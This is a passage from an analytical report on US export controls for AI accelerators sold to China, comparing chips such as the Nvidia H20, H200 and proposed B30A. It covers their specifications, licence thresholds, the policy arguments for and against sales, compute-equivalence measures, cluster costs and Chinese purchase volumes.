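| Intel Gaudi 2, China version | 2022 | 100% | Unchanged | 88% kept | Launched; sales unknown |
| Nvidia H20 | 2023 | 15% | 20% more capacity, 19% more bandwidth | Unchanged | Sold |
| AMD MI308 | 2023 | At most about 18% | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged | Sold |
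| Intel Gaudi 3, China versions | 2023 | 8–10% at most | Unchanged | No cut required | Announced only |

The three chips designed for the 2023 limits differ more in use than one would expect from their TPP. The next table applies the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits to a single chip. It assumes that the MI308 has 480 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and the MI300X's full memory, and that Gaudi 3 has 150 TFLOP/s at both bit lengths. All speeds are theoretical maximums.

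| | H20 | MI308 | Gaudi 3, China version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to process a 4,000-token prompt | 1.9 s | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Tokens per second for one user | 57 | 76 | 53 |
| 8,000-token conversations that fit | 9 | 46 | 22 |
| Tokens per second with memory full | 385 | 1,280 | 640 |

When each chip's memory is full, the MI308 produces more than three times as much text as the H20, mainly because it holds five times as many conversations. The Gaudi 3 version also produces more text than the H20, despite having half the 8-bit compute. These leads shrink when an operator spreads the model over several chips, as does the H20's lead over the H100. The 141 GB version of the H20 would also close much of the gap.

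## H200, MI325X and the proposed B30A: limits drawn around existing chips

From 2022 to 2025, the US government set limits and chipmakers designed chips to fit them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead set ceilings to fit two chips already on sale, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and agreed to consider licences for selling them to China. Neither chip was cut down for export, so a Chinese buyer with a licence gets the same product as an American one. The H200 has 6.7 times the compute of the H20.

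### The January 2026 ceilings

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, and the H200 and MI325X both exceed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to review applications with a presumption of denial. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s.

| | TPP | Share of ceiling | Memory bandwidth | Share of ceiling |
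|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | | 6,500 GB/s | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 GB/s | 92% |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | about 28,800 | 137% | 3,700 GB/s | 57% |

The H200 has the same compute as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five older ones. The MI325X likewise has the MI300X's compute with faster memory. A TPP ceiling of 16,000 would have been enough for the H200, so the bureau probably chose 21,000 to include AMD's chip. Intel's Gaudi 3 exceeds the ceiling because of its fast 16-bit arithmetic.

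The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for US customers. It can export to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to US customers, for example, it could export up to one million to China. A new chip made only for China could not qualify because it would have no US shipments.

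An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. It checks compute, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the figures in the application. The bureau sets ceilings for only two of these, compute and memory bandwidth. The tests must take place in the United States, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

### H200 and H20 compared

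| | H200 | H20, 96 GB | H20, 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | 1,979 | 296 | 296 |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ridge point at 8 bits | 412 | 74 | 62 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's compute but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of the original 96 GB H20. Compute is its only advantage over the 141 GB version. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H200 processes the prompt as fast as an H100 and then generates at most 68 tokens per second for a single user. The 141 GB H20 has the same limit, and the 96 GB version's limit is 57.

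Most real workloads fall between these extremes. On DeepSeek's models, H200s produced about three times as much output per chip as Ant Group's H20s. The gain in pretraining should be similar or larger, because the H200 matches the H800's compute and has faster links.

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200 13 times the compute of the H20, which is twice the true ratio. It divides the H200's 3,958 TFLOP/s by the H20's 296, but Nvidia doubles the H200 figure to account for skipped zeros (sparsity), while the H20 figure is dense and has no such doubling.

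In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) write that the H200 exceeds the export thresholds "by almost 10x". That multiple is relative to a TPP of 1,600, below which density does not matter. But a chip with a die as large as the H200's can have a TPP of up to 2,400 without a licence or notice, and the H200's TPP is 6.6 times that.

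### Half a B300

Before approving the H200, the US government turned down a chip that Nvidia had proposed specifically for China. In August 2025, President Trump suggested he might allow a weaker version of Nvidia's best chip, the B300. "Take 30% to 50% off of it," he said, according to Domino Theory. Nine days later, Reuters (2025) reported that Nvidia was developing such a chip, tentatively called the B30A. Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed the company was discussing a new chip for China with the administration.

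The B300 joins two compute dies and eight memory stacks in one package. Tom's Hardware expected the B30A to have one die and four stacks. According to Jon Peddie Research, it would have 144 GB of memory and keep NVLink. Nvidia never released the chip, so the figures below are estimates, calculated as half of the B300's.

| | H200 | B30A (expected) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | 1,979 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 |
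| Dense TFLOP/s at 4 bits | Not supported | about 7,000 | about 14,000 |
| TPP | 15,832 | about 28,000 | about 56,000 |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | about 4 TB/s | about 8 TB/s |

Nvidia made the H20 by cutting only compute. The B30A would have had half the B300's compute and memory, and in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress expected it to cost half as much. A company could then match one B300 by buying two B30As. The main extra expense would be connecting twice as many chips, and the think tank estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same compute.

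The administration decided against allowing B30A sales to China in November 2025. Trump explained publicly that nobody "other than the United States" would get the most advanced chips. Critics of the sale objected more specifically that a limit on each chip does little if the buyer can order more chips. IFP estimated that even modest B30A sales would reduce the US lead over China in newly produced AI compute from 31 times to 4 times. In its most aggressive scenario, China would be slightly ahead.

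A month later, the government approved the H200, which is close to the B30A in performance. At 8 bits, the B30A would have been only about 14 percent faster, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth. The main difference is the B30A's 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP from about 18,000 to 28,000. Without that extra speed, the B30A would have been under both January ceilings, but the requirement that a chip already be on sale in the United States would still have excluded it.

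### Where the 23.6 and 3.54 come from

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, estimated how far the best exportable Nvidia chip trails the best one available in the United States. They found that approving the H200 could reduce the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both numbers are ratios of TPP:

- B300 to H20: 56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 23.6
- B300 to H200: 56,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 3.54

The B300 gets its highest TPP score at 4 bits, where 14,000 TFLOP/s gives 56,000. Its 16-bit rate of 2,250 TFLOP/s gives 36,000. The H20 and H200 have no 4-bit arithmetic, so comparing the three chips by TPP means comparing the B300's 4-bit rate with the 8-bit or 16-bit rates of the H20 and H200.

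| B300 compared with | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, as published | 23.6× | 3.54× |
| Compute at 8 or 16 bits | 15.2× | 2.3× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16× | 2.57× |

Leaving out 4-bit arithmetic makes both compute gaps about a third smaller. The reduction from one to the other is still 6.7-fold, because that is the difference in compute between the H200 and H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the new gap equals the one under the 2022 rules. The two are equal because the best chip Nvidia could sell to China then, the H800, has slower links than the H200 but the same TPP.

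Whether to count 4-bit arithmetic depends on how developers use it. As of December 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no flagship model trained with it. Nvidia's researchers had trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way with little loss of quality, but earlier number formats took three to four years to spread. When running models, older chips can also store parameters at 4 bits and calculate at 8, as Ant Group did on H20s. Storing parameters at 4 bits saves as much memory traffic on these chips as on a B300.

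The lower figure of 2.3 is therefore the better measure of the gap for training in 2025, and the gap will grow towards 3.54 as developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. It will also grow each time Nvidia releases a faster chip for other markets, unless the bureau raises the ceilings.

### The case against selling: frontier training and the US lead

Khan and colleagues argue that the speed of a single chip matters less than what it costs to build a whole cluster. They estimate that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more money. Their inputs show how this works. An eight-chip B300 server delivers 36,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and an H200 server 16,000, so a company needs 2.25 H200 servers for each B300 server. Relative to the B300 cluster, it would then pay

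- 1.23 times as much for servers, going by rental prices of $22.58 and $41.24 an hour
- 2.25 times as much for the network, which grows with the number of chips
- 1.52 times as much for energy.

Servers make up 71 percent of the B300 cluster's cost, the network 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the total is

0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45.

A large company can afford to pay about 50% more, especially with government subsidies. However, Khan and colleagues estimate that an H200 cluster would deliver only a fifth as much training per dollar as American developers' clusters if those developers could make full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

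Nvidia claims a much larger gap in its marketing, saying that its newer Blackwell chips run models 30 times as fast as the H200. Khan and colleagues attribute most of this to favourable test conditions. They divide the 30 by 2 for 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for Blackwell's larger NVLink groups and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, which leaves a factor of about 1.7. But for the NVLink adjustment, they assume that buyers could link more than eight H200s, a setup Nvidia no longer offers. Industry experts told them that Blackwell is 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as ordinary H200 servers for large mixture-of-experts models. Chinese developers run many such models, so this range is more relevant to them.

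The larger concern is total compute. Khan and colleagues estimate that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026, or 49 times as much counting 4-bit arithmetic. With unlimited H200 sales, the lead would shrink to between 1.3 and 4 times at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit arithmetic.

McGuire reaches a similar conclusion from Huawei's production plans. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies shared the chips equally and each put its share in one data centre, each site would have almost three times the compute of the largest data centre operating in December 2025.

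The January rule would not have allowed sales on that scale. To export three million H200s, Nvidia would first have had to ship six million to US customers. Khan and colleagues estimate that only 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s were in use worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if all of those had been H200s in the United States, the export limit would have been 1.78 million.

McGuire's argument still holds at lower volumes. In his middle scenario, Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, has about 80 percent of the H200's TPP, so that output would equal at most 800,000 H200s. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C reaches only 60 percent of the H100's performance in practice, which would lower the total. Huawei does not plan to release a chip that outperforms the H200 until late 2027.

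H200 production could also take supplies from American buyers, because H200 and Blackwell chips use the same type of memory and similar packaging. The January rule protects US customers' orders and factory capacity for processors, but it does not mention memory or packaging capacity.

### The case for selling: keeping Chinese developers on US hardware

Most Chinese models run on Nvidia hardware, and their developers have written software for it. Supporters of the sales worry that cutting these developers off from American chips would push them to adapt that software to Huawei's chips, which would make those chips more useful to everyone else. Nvidia would lose customers and revenue, and Huawei could later compete with it in other countries.

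Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

There is some support for this view. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that export limits give the affected country a strong incentive to develop alternatives and have rarely worked for long. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still reached the United States and continental Europe. Khan and colleagues, who oppose the sales, accept that a complete ban might lead Beijing to send Huawei's chips to its most skilled developers, who would improve the software.

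Khan and colleagues doubt that selling H200s would prevent this. The Chinese government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips and could rent newer ones. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on the Huawei chips. Better software would also do little for Huawei while it cannot make enough chips. Because China's factories cannot meet demand, Khan and colleagues expect imported chips to add to the domestic supply rather than replace it.

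Both sides underestimated Beijing's willingness to refuse the chips. Khan and colleagues expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, and McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping by November.

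This weakens the administration's argument more than its critics'. Selling chips can keep Chinese developers on US hardware only if Beijing lets them buy enough, and it was willing to hold back its own companies to support domestic chipmakers. The critics' forecasts of a much smaller US lead did not come true either, but those forecasts depended on large sales.

Chinese developers can also rent American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 210 B300s. Because the threshold applies to combined TPP, companies cannot avoid it by using more, slower chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains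 that linked data centres count as one.

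## Counting compliant fleets in H100-equivalents and in money

The November 2026 rule on data centres adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips at a site. By that measure, about 5,070 H20s count the same as 760 H200s, although the H20s have more than five times the total memory bandwidth. Analysts who estimate China's computing power usually convert each type of chip into H100-equivalents, but the result for a fleet of H20s can vary eightfold depending on which specification they compare.

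### One fleet, several totals

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips by their peak dense 8-bit speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit TFLOP/s per chip ÷ 1,979

A fleet of 100,000 H20s therefore counts as 100,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 15,000 H100s.

The research group chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely, both to run and to train models. The choice of format makes no difference to the count for most chips, including the H20. Exceptions include Intel's Gaudi 3, which counts as 0.9 H100s at 8 bits but 1.8 at 16 bits, and the B300, which counts as 2.3 H100s at 8 bits but 3.5 by TPP.

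Epoch AI calls the unit an "imperfect proxy" for real performance. For the H20, other measures give very different totals. The last three rows use the measured speeds from earlier sections, some of which compare the H20 with the H800 instead of the H100.

| Measure | One H20, in H100s | 100,000 H20s, in H100s | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute or TPP | 0.15 | 15,000 | Comparing chips with the export limits |
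| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 119,000 | Decode with few users or light attention arithmetic |
| Memory capacity | 1.20 | 120,000 | How many models and conversations fit |
| Serving DeepSeek's models | 0.26–0.33 | 26,000–33,000 | Capacity to serve similar models |
| Pretraining | 0.3–0.4 | 30,000–40,000 | Capacity to train new models |
| Rollouts with long answers | 0.42–0.95 | 42,000–95,000 | Capacity for reinforcement learning |

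The measured totals fall between the two extremes because real work is limited partly by compute and partly by memory bandwidth. Suppose compute limits an H100 for a share c of its working time and memory bandwidth limits it for the rest. An H20 takes 6.69 times as long over the first part and 0.84 times as long over the second, so

H100-equivalents per H20 = 1 ÷ (6.69 × c + 0.84 × (1 − c)).

| Share of the H100's time limited by compute | 100,000 H20s, in H100s |
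|---|---|
| 0% | 119,000 |
| 10% | 70,000 |
| 25% | 43,000 |
| 50% | 27,000 |
| 100% | 15,000 |

The H20 outperforms the H100 only on workloads where compute limits less than about 3 percent of the H100's running time. An analyst who converts H20s to H100-equivalents by bandwidth therefore assumes that the chips do almost nothing but decode. The formula behind the 3 percent figure is only a rough guide, because some tasks limited by bandwidth on an H100 are limited by compute on an H20, while H20s tend to reach a larger share of their peak compute than H100s do.

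The ratio of two chips' serving speeds isn't fixed, even for a single model. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency together limit a chip's output. For each cost per token, it finds the batch size and the way of splitting the model across chips that give each user the fastest answers. This produces a curve of speed against cost for each chip, so the better chip for slow, cheap service may not be the better one for fast service.

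Epoch AI has since developed a separate measure for running models. Its research page *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index from November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as compute. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Estimating how many chips China has

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database explains how the group works this out from revenue:

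Chips sold = Nvidia's compute revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia had $102.3 billion in compute revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the H20's share at about 13 percent, or $13.3 billion. At Epoch's 2024 price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, that is 890,000 to 1.33 million H20s. Epoch runs its model with many random values drawn from ranges like these, then reports the median and an interval that contains 90 percent of the results. The top of the interval is usually about twice the bottom.

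The evidence for the A800 and H800 is weaker. Nvidia never reported revenue for either, so Epoch AI infers their numbers from what Chinese customers spent on Nvidia chips at the time. Epoch AI also assumes that every H20 went to China, although Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer elsewhere, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data on chip owners. That would be about 44,000 chips, or 3 percent of the total.

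Epoch AI checked its model against sales totals that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave in October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. Huang's totals excluded China, so they don't directly test the model's estimates for compliant chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to list China's legal purchases and Huawei's output. The first two columns of figures below are ChinaTalk's, and the third converts the same chips by memory bandwidth. This conversion assumes that all A100s and A800s have 80 GB of memory, all H20s have 96 GB, and the MI308 kept the MI300X's full bandwidth. The Huawei bandwidths come from Blablová and Rahman.

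| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents by compute | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, bought before the limits | 198,000 | 62,000 | 118,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |
| MI308 | 32,500 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |

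The MI308's compute figure is almost certainly too high. It implies about 1,310 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits per chip, half the speed of an uncapped MI300X. That speed would give the chip a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the level at which every chip needs a licence. At the highest speed the 2023 limits allow without a licence or notice, 32,500 MI308s would count as about 7,900 H100s. The error hardly affects the national total, but it shows that a conversion can be wrong even when the chip count is right.

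Khan and colleagues estimate nearly the same number of H20s, 1.46 million by the end of 2025. They take 1 million for 2024 from an industry estimate and add 460,000 for 2025, based on sales of $5.25 billion at $11,500 each. The agreement is not strong confirmation because both estimates depend on Nvidia's reported revenue and similar prices. By Khan and colleagues' count, H20s made up 29 percent of Hopper chips installed worldwide but less than 6 percent of their compute.

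### What a single total hides

The choice of unit can change which supplier appears to matter most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated compute. In ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's chips have 1.6 times the compute of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally, but the Nvidia chips have 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, mostly because of the H20.

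The choice of measure also changes how smuggled chips compare with legal purchases. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, roughly as much compute as China had bought legally since 2020. Most of the smuggled chips were uncapped models such as the H100, H200 and B200. Even if all of them were H200s, they would have the memory bandwidth of only about 650,000 H100s, compared with 2.1 million for the legal purchases.

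Published totals for China also differ in which chips they include.

| Estimate | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, official Nvidia sales | Nvidia chips sold to mainland Chinese companies since 2022 | 400,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips | Just over 5% of world compute |
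| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including chips made there, estimated from customs records | About 10% of world compute |
| ChinaTalk | Legal, smuggled and domestic chips, plus chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of world compute |

ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents has a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented compute abroad is the largest part, at about 1 million, and has the least evidence behind it. Chinese-made chips add about 900,000, and legal and smuggled imports add roughly 450,000 each. A companion article estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need for the models they train and serve, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately, but with intervals this wide the match could be partly luck.

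Estimates of smuggled chips are especially sensitive to new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after reports of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to China. Epoch AI estimates 300,000 to 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with any of these. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

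None of the totals measures how much compute one developer can use at once. Many companies share China's chips, and a training run needs thousands of them on the same fast network.

### Rental prices per unit of compute and bandwidth

Yan and colleagues put the rental price of an H800 at $5.28 an hour and that of an H20 at $1.85. They credit both prices to ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer paper, but in that paper 1.85 is the H20's price relative to an L20, so the dollar signs are probably a mistake. DeepSeek assumed only $2 an hour for an H800, which at the same ratio would put the H20 at about $0.70. The comparison between the two chips still holds because it depends only on the ratio of their prices.

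| | H800 | H20 | H20 compared with H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed price per hour | $5.28 | $1.85 | 2.9 times cheaper |
| Per 1,000 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | $2.67 | $6.25 | 2.3 times dearer |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $1.58 | $0.46 | 3.4 times cheaper |
| Per 100 GB of memory | $6.60 | $1.93 | 3.4 times cheaper |
| Per 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth | $1.32 | $0.21 | 6.4 times cheaper |

At these prices, renting 100,000 H20s costs the same as renting 35,000 H800s. The H20 is therefore better value for any job in which it does more than 35 percent of an H800's work. Rollouts with long answers qualify, at 42 to 95 percent, and pretraining is close to break-even, at 30 to 40 percent. The H20 is worse value for serving DeepSeek's models, at 26 to 33 percent, so each token costs 5 to 37 percent more than on H800s.

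These results assume that a customer can rent as many of either chip as it wants. They also leave out the difficulty of running a job on three times as many chips, which probably contributed to the H20's threefold cost disadvantage in Yan and colleagues' training tests. The disadvantage was about the same for models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

### The cost of building a training cluster

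A company that builds its own cluster has to pay for much more than chips. The following model compares H100s with H20s, using these assumptions:

- **Chips:** An H100 costs $24,400 and an H20 $12,200. The first is an industry estimate from 2023 that Epoch AI cites, and the second is the middle of the group's range for 2024.
- **Servers:** An eight-chip H100 server costs 38 percent more than the chips in it, also according to Epoch AI, which adds $9,400 per chip. The H20 uses the same kind of server, so the model adds the same amount.
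- **Network:** SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists one 400-gigabit network connection per H100, and the model gives each H20 one as well. At Khan and colleagues' ratio of 19 to 71 between network and server costs, the network comes to $9,000 per H100, and the model uses the same amount for each H20.
- **Power:** Khan and colleagues' 10 percent share for energy comes to $4,800 per H100. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the other equipment draw 1,472 watts. An H20 is rated 300 watts lower, which reduces its energy cost to $3,800.
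- **Floor space:** Each server takes up the same space. The model counts servers but does not put a price on the building.

Khan and colleagues' percentages apply to the cost of a cluster spread over its working life, so using them with purchase prices gives only a rough estimate. By this estimate, an installed H100 costs $47,600 and an installed H20 costs $34,400. The H20 chip alone costs half as much as the H100, but once installed in a cluster it costs 72 percent as much.

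The table compares 15,000 H100s with two H20 clusters. The first matches the H100s' peak compute. The second has three H20s for each H100, roughly the ratio needed to match the useful compute of H800s in real training.

| | 15,000 H100s | 100,000 H20s (equal peak compute) | 45,000 H20s (equal useful compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $366 million | $1,220 million | $549 million |
| Rest of the servers | $141 million | $940 million | $423 million |
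| Network | $135 million | $900 million | $405 million |
| Energy | $72 million | $380 million | $171 million |
| Total | $714 million | $3,440 million | $1,548 million |
| Relative to H100s | 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Servers to house | 1,875 | 12,500 | 5,625 |
| Power draw | 22 MW | 117 MW | 53 MW |

Server parts, network connections and floor space grow in direct proportion to the number of chips, and energy use grows nearly in proportion. Nvidia can lower the price of an H20, but not these other costs. Even if the chips were free, the cluster with equal useful compute would cost $999 million, or 40 percent more than the H100 cluster. The one with equal peak compute would cost three times as much as the H100 cluster.

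The network could cost more than the table shows. Khan and colleagues note that its cost rises in steps, because a cluster above a certain size needs another layer of switches. A builder could save money by having each pair of H20s share one connection, as Ant Group did in its servers. This would lower the cost of the 45,000-chip cluster from 2.2 to 1.9 times that of the H100 cluster, but it would slow the exchange of gradients.

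This model is much less favourable to the H20 than rental prices. Installing an H20 costs 72 percent as much as installing an H100, but the H20's listed rental price is only 35 percent of the H800's. Scarcity may explain part of the difference, because Nvidia could not freely sell H800s to China after October 2023 and owners could charge more for the ones already there. ByteDance's price ratio may also reflect the chips alone.

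For work that depends only on memory bandwidth, the H20 is better than the H100 by either method. It would take 119,000 H100s to match the bandwidth of 100,000 H20s, and they would cost $5.7 billion by the same model, compared with $3.4 billion for the H20s.

### TPP per dollar

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar of purchase price as the H20. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP, so they must have used a B300 price about 4.6 times the H20's.

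At the same price ratio, the B300 offers only 3.3 times the H20's 8-bit compute per dollar, and the H20 offers 2.3 times the B300's memory bandwidth per dollar.

These comparisons include only chip prices, so they leave out what a buyer saves on other equipment by using fewer, faster chips. Suppose the server parts and network for each B300 cost the same as for an H100, and its energy cost rises with its power draw. An installed B300 would then cost only about 2.4 times as much as an installed H20, and its lead in TPP per dollar would grow from 5.16 times to about 10 times. At 8 bits, the lead would be about 6 times.

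The underlying prices are also uncertain, because Nvidia usually doesn't publish official prices for its top data-centre chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find precise prices for about a third of the GPUs in their data and left those chips out of their per-dollar analysis.

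## What Chinese buyers bought and paid, and what that reveals

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had bought roughly 1.5 million H20s at about $13,000 each. That is around half the price of an H100, which has nearly seven times the compute. They paid a lot for the compute they got, which suggests the chip is useful. But purchases also depend on what the US and Chinese governments allow and on what else buyers can get. H20 sales fell almost to nothing in the second half of 2025, although the chip had not changed.

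### Nvidia's sales to China since 2022

Nvidia rarely reports revenue for a single chip, so the table combines its own figures with outside estimates.

| Period | Chip | Units | Revenue | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to late 2023 | A800 | About 121,000 | Not reported | Not published |
| March to late 2023 | H800 | About 116,000 | Not reported | Not published |
| Year to January 2025 | H20 | 890,000 to 1.33 million | About $13.3 billion | $10,000–15,000 |
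| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 | About 400,000 | $4.6 billion | About $11,500 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | H20 | None to China | None from China | |
| Quarter to October 2025 | H20 | About 4,000 | About $50 million | $12,000–14,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | Few | Not reported | Not published |
| Quarter to October 2026 | H200 and other licensed Hopper products | 55,000 to 98,000 | $2.4 billion | Over 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server on the unofficial market |
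| From early 2027 | RTX PRO 5500 | Over 6 million ordered | None yet | About $11,400 |

The A800 and H800 counts come from ChinaTalk, and the H20 figures for the year to January 2025 are Epoch AI's estimates. Blablová and Rahman estimate that about a million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia reported the $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025. Dividing that by the $11,500 per chip that Khan and colleagues use gives 400,000 chips.

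Tom's Hardware reported the later H20 price of $12,000 to $14,000. The $50 million in quarterly H20 revenue comes from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. This was less than a thousandth of Nvidia's total revenue that quarter, which was $57 billion according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

The H200 count is the least certain because it assumes that a licensed chip cost between $24,400 and $44,000, the range of published H100 prices.

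### What the H20's price tracks

The table uses $13,000 as the price of an H20. Whether that looks cheap depends on which H100 price it is compared with, the 2023 industry estimate of $24,400 or the original retail price of $44,000 that Blablová and Rahman give.

| | H100 at $24,400 | H100 at $44,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 price as share of H100 price | 53% | 30% |
| H20 price if it followed compute | $3,600 | $6,600 |
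| H20 price if it followed memory bandwidth | $29,100 | $52,500 |

The H20's actual price is two to four times what its compute would justify, but less than half what its bandwidth would. The price is much closer to what its measured performance would justify. That performance ranges from about 26 percent of an uncapped or H800 chip's when serving DeepSeek's models to 95 percent in the most favourable rollout test. Buyers may therefore have paid for the work the chip does rather than for any one specification.

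This comparison has a weakness, however, because the two chips did not compete for the same customers. Chinese companies could not legally buy an H100 at either price. Nvidia also had a reason to keep the H20's price up, because the chip costs at least as much to make as an H100.

Huawei's Ascend 910B is a better comparison because Chinese companies could buy it legally. Blablová and Rahman give its price as 120,000 yuan, or about $16,000.

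| | H20 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $13,000 | $16,000 |
| Dense TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 148 | 376 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Price per TFLOP/s | $88 | $43 |
| Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $3,250 | $10,000 |

If buyers had cared only about peak compute, the H20 would have had to cost less than $6,300 to compete with the 910B, but they paid twice that. The H20's memory bandwidth probably accounts for some of the difference and Nvidia's software for the rest, though these two prices aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

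Nvidia's software advantage doesn't affect price comparisons between its own compliant chips. At the relative prices ByteDance used for planning, an H20 cost 1.85 times as much as an L20, which puts the L20 at about $7,000. The H20 has only 24 percent more compute than the L20, but it has twice the memory, 4.6 times the memory bandwidth and NVLink. Buyers evidently paid extra for at least some of these features.

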